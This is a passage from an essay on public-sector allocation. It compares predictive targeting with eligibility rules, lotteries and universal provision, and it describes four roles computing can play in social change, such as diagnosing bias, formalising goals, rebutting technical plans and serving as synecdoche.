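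Some alternatives require no predictions about people. An eligibility rule might offer legal aid to every tenant who has received a court notice and earns less than a set amount. Tenants can check whether they qualify and argue about the limit. The rule will miss tenants who earn just above the limit, and officials may choose categories for poor reasons, as Johnson and Zhang found with housing vouchers.

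If more people qualify than the agency can help, it can draw lots. A lottery costs almost nothing, gives everyone who qualifies the same chance, and lets the agency measure whether the help works. In the school example, a lottery for 200 places would reach about 120 pupils in need. That is fewer than choosing schools would reach, but more than perfect predictions about individual pupils would reach if making them used over 40 percent of the budget. Lotteries are more attractive when forecasts are poor. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends Shirali and colleagues' comparison to cases where privacy or other constraints limit the data, which would tend to make any ranking less reliable. An agency can also give places to the few people whose need is obvious and draw lots among the rest.

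Helping everyone ensures that nobody in need is missed. It is also cheaper than even perfect targeting if finding the people in need would cost more than helping the people who aren't. For the 1,000 pupils, the prediction system would have to cost more than 400,000 dollars, which is unlikely. If the help were a text message costing five cents, the threshold would be 20 dollars, too small a saving to justify building a model.

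Liu and colleagues recommend counting everything an institution spends on formulating, developing and maintaining a model, and asking whether another change to the programme would do more good. They also warn that predictive tools can make cuts look legitimate by managing a shortage that more money could end.

### What models can do without deciding

Someone can reject a tool for individual decisions without rejecting modelling. Abebe and colleagues describe four ways computing can support social change, each with its own risks.

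Measurement can help diagnose a problem. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial facial analysis systems worked worse for women and for people with darker skin, and Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements. However, institutions may start to aim for a good result on the measure itself. Some employers, for example, treat meeting the 80 percent rule for hiring tests as all that fairness requires. A diagnosis can also fail to bring about change, as with homelessness, which persists even though its extent is well known.

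Computing can also force people to state a vague goal precisely. Suppose a city has one subsidy to protect a family from financial hardship, and two families could receive it. The subsidy would lower the first family's risk from 90 to 80 percent, or the second family's from 40 to 10 percent. The city should choose the second family if it wants the fewest families in hardship, but the first if it wants to protect whoever is most at risk. Abebe and colleagues report that ranking households by two such goals can produce exactly opposite orders. Residents could use this kind of exercise to find out what they disagree about, even if nobody builds a tool. The risk is that they stop discussing whatever is hard to quantify.

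The third role is rebuttal, which means showing that a technical plan cannot do what its supporters hope. The US immigration enforcement agency wanted an algorithm to assess whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. Computing experts wrote that no method could do this reliably, and the agency later abandoned the plan. But if critics object only to errors, the vendor can respond with a more accurate product. Some opponents of facial recognition by police therefore argue that a perfectly accurate system would be worse. Opponents of a tool should say whether better accuracy would change their minds.

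Abebe and colleagues call the last role synecdoche, the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* describes three automated public services, and it probably drew more readers to poverty than a book about welfare policy would have. But people may blame the software and forget the policy, as they might if they remembered the Dutch childcare benefits scandal only as a story about an algorithm.
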